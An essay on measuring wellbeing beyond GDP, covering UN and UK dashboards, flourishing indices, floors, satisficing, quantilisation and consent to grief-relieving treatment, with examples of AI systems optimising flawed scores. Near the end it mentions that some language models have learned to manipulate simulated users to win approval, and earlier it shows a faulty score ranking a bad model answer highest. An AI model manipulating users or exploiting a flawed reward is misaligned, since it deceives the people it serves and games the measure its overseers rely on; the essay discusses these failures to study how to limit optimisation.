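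Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, is an even cruder guide. In remarks published as the Daily Tribune's *Bring the GDP Dashboard's indicators to life* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained that GDP counts deforestation and overfishing and does not distinguish between income that goes to billionaires and income that goes to the poor. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of American national income, gave Congress a similar warning in 1934. Yet GDP is still the number governments watch most closely, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026). The Point's *UN takes a step towards ending GDP era* describes how Australia's treasurer, for example, presented GDP growth as a sign of the economy's health in his May 2026 budget speech.

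This is a good argument for treating wellbeing scores as evidence, but it gives no reason to maximise them. A hunch even has one advantage over a score, because nobody can optimise for it very far.

Governments that publish wellbeing figures mostly use them as evidence. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, covering people's feelings and evaluations of their lives as well as health, education, security, inequality and the state of the environment. Close to half the indicators come from the UN's existing development goals, so most countries already have some of the data. The group also wants a few headline figures for politicians and the public, which might renew the temptation to chase one number. Member states still have to agree on a plan in the General Assembly, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General’s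 High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026).

Britain already has such a dashboard. Statisticians publish 59 measures every year and seven headline measures every quarter. The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) reported in September that fewer people had low life satisfaction than five years earlier, during the pandemic, but that more young people were out of work and education, and people rated their health lower.

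HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* lets British officials give wellbeing effects a monetary value when choosing between projects, where the evidence allows. The Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* explains that no single headline figure decides whether a project is good value. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, the Treasury does not simply rank projects with different objectives by their ratio of benefits to costs. This is weak optimisation at most, and there is little risk that it would take away anyone's grief. Campaigners complain that officials use wellbeing values inconsistently, and they may be right that good programmes lose out, but the inconsistency also prevents any one measure from deciding everything.

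### Longer lists of goods

Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, devised one of the best-known flourishing indices. People answer two questions, on a scale from 0 to 10, about each of six areas of life: happiness and satisfaction, physical and mental health, sense of purpose, character, relationships, and financial security. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) explains that VanderWeele regards the first five as good in themselves and financial security as a means to them.

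This index accounts for striving better than a single question about mood does. A medical student who is exhausted but finds her work worthwhile would lose points for happiness but gain them for purpose. The index accounts less well for grief and longing. A widower who longs for his wife may lose points for happiness, for mental health and on a question about whether his relationships are as satisfying as he would want, and he gains none for feeling a sorrow that fits his loss.

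Ruan and colleagues propose a longer list for judging AI systems. Their six dimensions are physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and they combine survey answers with other records, such as rates of volunteering or sickness absence. If Fⱼ is the level of each dimension, wⱼ its weight and C the cost of introducing a system, they calculate

F = Σⱼ wⱼ · Fⱼ

Return on Flourishing = (change in F) / C

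The extra records can reveal losses that people do not feel. Someone may feel no lonelier than last year although she sees her family less and has fewer people to call when she is ill. But records are ambiguous too. More people may use a counselling service because more are distressed or because appointments are easier to get.

Neither list includes achievement as a separate item, though the psychologist Martin Seligman's does. Ruan and colleagues welcome additions, so they could easily include it. The harder problem is that nobody can be sure a list is complete. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) retells James Scott's history of eighteenth-century German forestry. Foresters who wanted timber planted trees at exact intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and their method became the world standard for a century. But the soil had depended on leaf litter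 and a variety of plants, and after several generations the forests began to die. A forester with a longer list might have added game and berries, but probably not dead leaves. Sorrow may similarly support attachment in some way nobody has noticed, though the forestry example is not evidence that it does.

A longer list of welfare measures also needs weights if the measures are to be combined into an index. A dashboard avoids this calculation by reporting each measure separately. But a regulator deciding whether to approve or ban a companion chatbot that improves its users' mood and weakens their friendships must still judge which change matters more.

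Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has calibrated their weights or tested the measure in the field, and they say it is not a ready-made reward function for AI. Yet they propose including flourishing in what AI systems maximise, and giving it more weight as AI makes other things abundant. Because their total is a weighted sum, a system that maximised it could give up one dimension entirely for a larger gain in another. To guard against this, they add minimum levels.

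### Floors

A floor is a minimum that the optimiser may not go below, however much it could gain elsewhere. Suppose the woman with twelve units of time and attention must keep at least 3 units each of achievement and attachment. An optimiser that maximises her mood then has to stop at 6, and the value of her life is

√6 + √3 + √3 ≈ 5.91

Without floors, all twelve units go into mood and her life is worth 3.46, compared with 6.00 under the best possible division. The floors prevent nearly all of that loss.

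Floors also help when they are set too low. With floors of only 1 unit, her life is worth 5.16, which recovers two-thirds of the loss. Floors that are too high can do harm, since a minimum of 6 units each for achievement and attachment would leave no room for mood and reduce the value to 4.90. Leaving out a good entirely does the most harm. If the rule protects 3 units of achievement and nothing else, the optimiser gives her 9 units of mood and no attachment, and her life is worth 4.73.

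Whoever sets the floors therefore has to know which goods matter, roughly how much of each is enough, and whether there are resources to meet all the minimums at once. They must also be able to tell when a good has fallen too low, but designers often leave a good out of a measure precisely because it is hard to observe. If an official checks attachment by counting family visits, the optimiser can keep the number of visits the same and cut each one to five minutes. The right level also varies between people. A contented hermit, for example, needs less company than most. A floor also tends to become the usual level. In the example, the woman ends up with exactly 3 units of achievement and 3 of attachment, because any more of either would lower her mood.

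Ruan and colleagues want the people affected by an AI system to help set the thresholds, instead of leaving the decision to whoever introduces it. They imagine a company that brings AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but the workers lose autonomy, financial security and a sense of meaning. The company would have to redesign the work, for example by guaranteeing retraining and leaving real decisions to people, before introducing the system more widely.

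Minimum levels work well for striving and attachment, but a required minimum of sorrow would be absurd. A government can instead protect people's opportunity to grieve. Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well people are doing by what they are really able to do and be, offers a way to describe this opportunity. A widow has it if she can take time off work, follow her own customs and refuse treatment without losing her job. She remains free to recover within a fortnight. Similarly, a school can go on teaching the violin after machines play it better, without requiring anyone to practise.

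### Satisficing

Another remedy is to optimise less. Maier and colleagues conclude that optimisation needs a limit in principle, since nobody can tell in advance when it will start to do harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives this idea some mathematical support. It proves that, under certain conditions, however little we tell a machine about what we want, some measure would lead it to improve on the present if its abilities are limited enough. The proof doesn't identify that measure.

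The simplest limit is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. If the woman with twelve units aims for a mood of at least 4 and changes no more than she has to, she moves from 2 units of mood to 4, and her life reaches its best value. But a mood of 12 also meets the target, so an optimiser that may choose any mood of at least 4 can still ruin her life. The rule therefore needs the preference for small changes as well as the minimum.

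A government might aim for an average life satisfaction of 7.5 instead of 10. It could then leave alone longings that lower people's ratings by a tenth of a point. It could also leave alone the widower whose rating fell to 3, because other people's higher scores could make up for his. A rule that every person must reach 7.5 would require it to raise his rating. The drawback of an average target is that the government stops when it could do more. If it could raise a million people from 7.5 to 8 for a year, stopping would forgo 500,000 WELLBYs, or £6.5 billion at the 2021 value. Some of those people might be lonely or in pain, and they would benefit from the help.

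### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser as a compromise between maximising a score and choosing at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a program scored only on the money it makes on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from the options that people ordinarily choose, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the best few per cent. If it picks from the best tenth, no option can be more than ten times as likely as it is when people choose, so very rare disasters stay rare. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

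*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example whose numbers show how this works. A language model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a faulty measure scores them at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the bad answer comes out on top. The average true quality then depends on how selective we are:

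| How the answer is chosen | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.40 |
| At random from the best 5% | 0.70 |
| At random from the best 10% | 0.80 |
| At random from the best 51% | 0.88 |
| At random from all answers | 0.74 |

Choosing from the top 10% of answers by score is twice as good as maximising the score, but choosing from the top 5% is worse than ignoring it, because 40% of the answers in that group are bad. Someone who got good results with 10% and tried 5% to improve on them would therefore lose everything she had gained, and she could not tell this from the scores.

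Quantilisation also gives up real gains. In the earlier example, a government has 1,000 programmes, of which 997 have true benefits between 0 and 1 point and three raise people's survey answers by 3 points without benefiting them. Choosing at random from the top 100 has an expected benefit of about 0.92 points, whereas the top-scoring programme does nothing. But suppose those three programmes are medical breakthroughs that really do raise satisfaction by 3 points. Choosing the top programme then gains 3 points, while choosing at random from the top 100 gains about 1.01 on average, which gives up two-thirds of the benefit. Judged by expected benefit alone, the government should take the top programme if it is more than about 32% sure that the breakthroughs are real. If a false breakthrough would lower welfare by 3 points instead of doing nothing, that threshold rises to about 66%.

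Using the method repeatedly can undo its protection, even when each step is cautious. If the government keeps the top 100 programmes one year, treats those as its ordinary options the next year and keeps the top ten, and then repeats the process in the third year to leave only one, the average true benefit falls from 0.92 to 0.70 and then to zero.

*Embedded Agency* also asks where the trusted options come from. For grief there is a fairly good answer today. Most ordinary help for bereaved people consists of company, ritual and conversation, so a quantiliser that chose among the better examples would leave sorrow largely alone. The same method would offer no protection in a society where doctors routinely gave mourners a pill. It copies what people already do, so it protects grief, longing and striving only as far as current practice does.

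### Severe suffering first

Governments could also use the scores mainly to find people whose lives are going very badly. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, but that there is no similar call to make a contented person happier. One can agree with Popper without being a negative utilitarian. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but they also count benefits to everyone else, so they have no reason to prefer an empty world.

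This aim also works with a less precise measure. A man whose rating rises from 8 to 10 may be happier or may just expect less of life, but a woman who gives a rating of 1 every month is very probably in trouble on almost any theory of welfare. The aim also has an end point, because officials have no reason to keep raising the scores of people who are above the line. It would not cover ordinary sorrow, homesickness or disappointment after a failed audition.

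It is hard to say where to draw the line for low life satisfaction. Britain's statisticians classify answers from 0 to 4 out of 10 as low, and a government could try to reduce the number of people who give them. Suppose three people answer 4 and one answers 0. Raising the three to 5 cuts the number below the line from four to one, whereas raising the fourth person from 0 to 4 doesn't reduce it at all. A government with this target would therefore neglect the person who was worst off. If it instead tried to reduce the total number of points by which people fall short of 5, which is 8 here, it would help the fourth person first, because that removes 4 points and helping the other three removes only 3.

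Neither method separates grief from other misery. The widower who rated his life at 3 for six months is below the line, as are people with untreated depression. To distinguish them, officials would need to know how long he has felt like this, whether he can still look after himself and whether he wants relief. The last question needs careful wording, because his suffering is unwanted in the sense that he never wanted his wife to die, but he might still refuse a pill that took it away. People who have learned not to complain, like Sen's widows, may never fall below the line, so a search for severe suffering has to include illness and hunger as well as survey answers.

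Priority for the worst off should not be absolute. A government that helped nobody else until it had ended all severe suffering could spend its whole budget on a few people whom no known treatment helps, while a million others stayed mildly lonely. It makes more sense to give the worst off first claim on money and research, but keep some of the budget for parks and music lessons.

### Relief on request

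When someone's suffering is both severe and fitting, as when their child dies, the severity is a reason to offer help, but the fittingness is a reason not to insist on it. Offering relief and letting people refuse it would respect both reasons. Freud could keep a clear head for as long as he wanted, one widow could take the grief pill while another declined it, and the violinist could go on practising. This protects all three things for anyone who wants them, without requiring an official to know what they are worth.

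But an offer can affect even the people who turn it down. Imagine that most employees who lose a parent take a pill on Friday and are back at work on Monday. A manager may then begin to wonder why one bereaved employee needs a fortnight off. The employee is free to refuse the pill, but refusing now puts her at a disadvantage that did not exist before the pill did. The right to take time off would protect her better than a consent form.

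A treatment can also cause people to approve of it. An emigrant who takes a drug that ends her longing for home will probably be glad she took it, and she would be just as glad if taking it had been a mistake. Doctors would learn more by asking people for their views before treatment, and again after a temporary drug had worn off. Whoever offers the treatment should also not benefit when people accept it. Rewarding a clinic or a chatbot for each acceptance would give it an incentive to become good at persuading people, and some language models have already learned to manipulate simulated users to gain approval.

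If we question people's reasons for accepting treatment, we should also question their reasons for refusing it. A widow may refuse help she badly needs because her neighbours would despise her for recovering too soon, and someone may endure pain because she grew up believing that happiness has to be earned. Other people shape every preference to some extent, so we cannot disregard a preference just because it was shaped. We can ask whether the person knows what the treatment does, has a real alternative and has had time to think. Someone who meets these conditions may still choose badly by an objective-list theorist's standards, but overruling her would require much more confidence in the list than is justified.

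Consent works best for a treatment that affects one adult. A minister cannot ask each of sixty million people whether they want a new airport, and a child cannot agree in advance to schooling that teaches her to expect little. If she learned never to long for anything, she would grow up with no wish to complain about that schooling, so her parents and teachers have to protect her chance to want things before she can ask for it.
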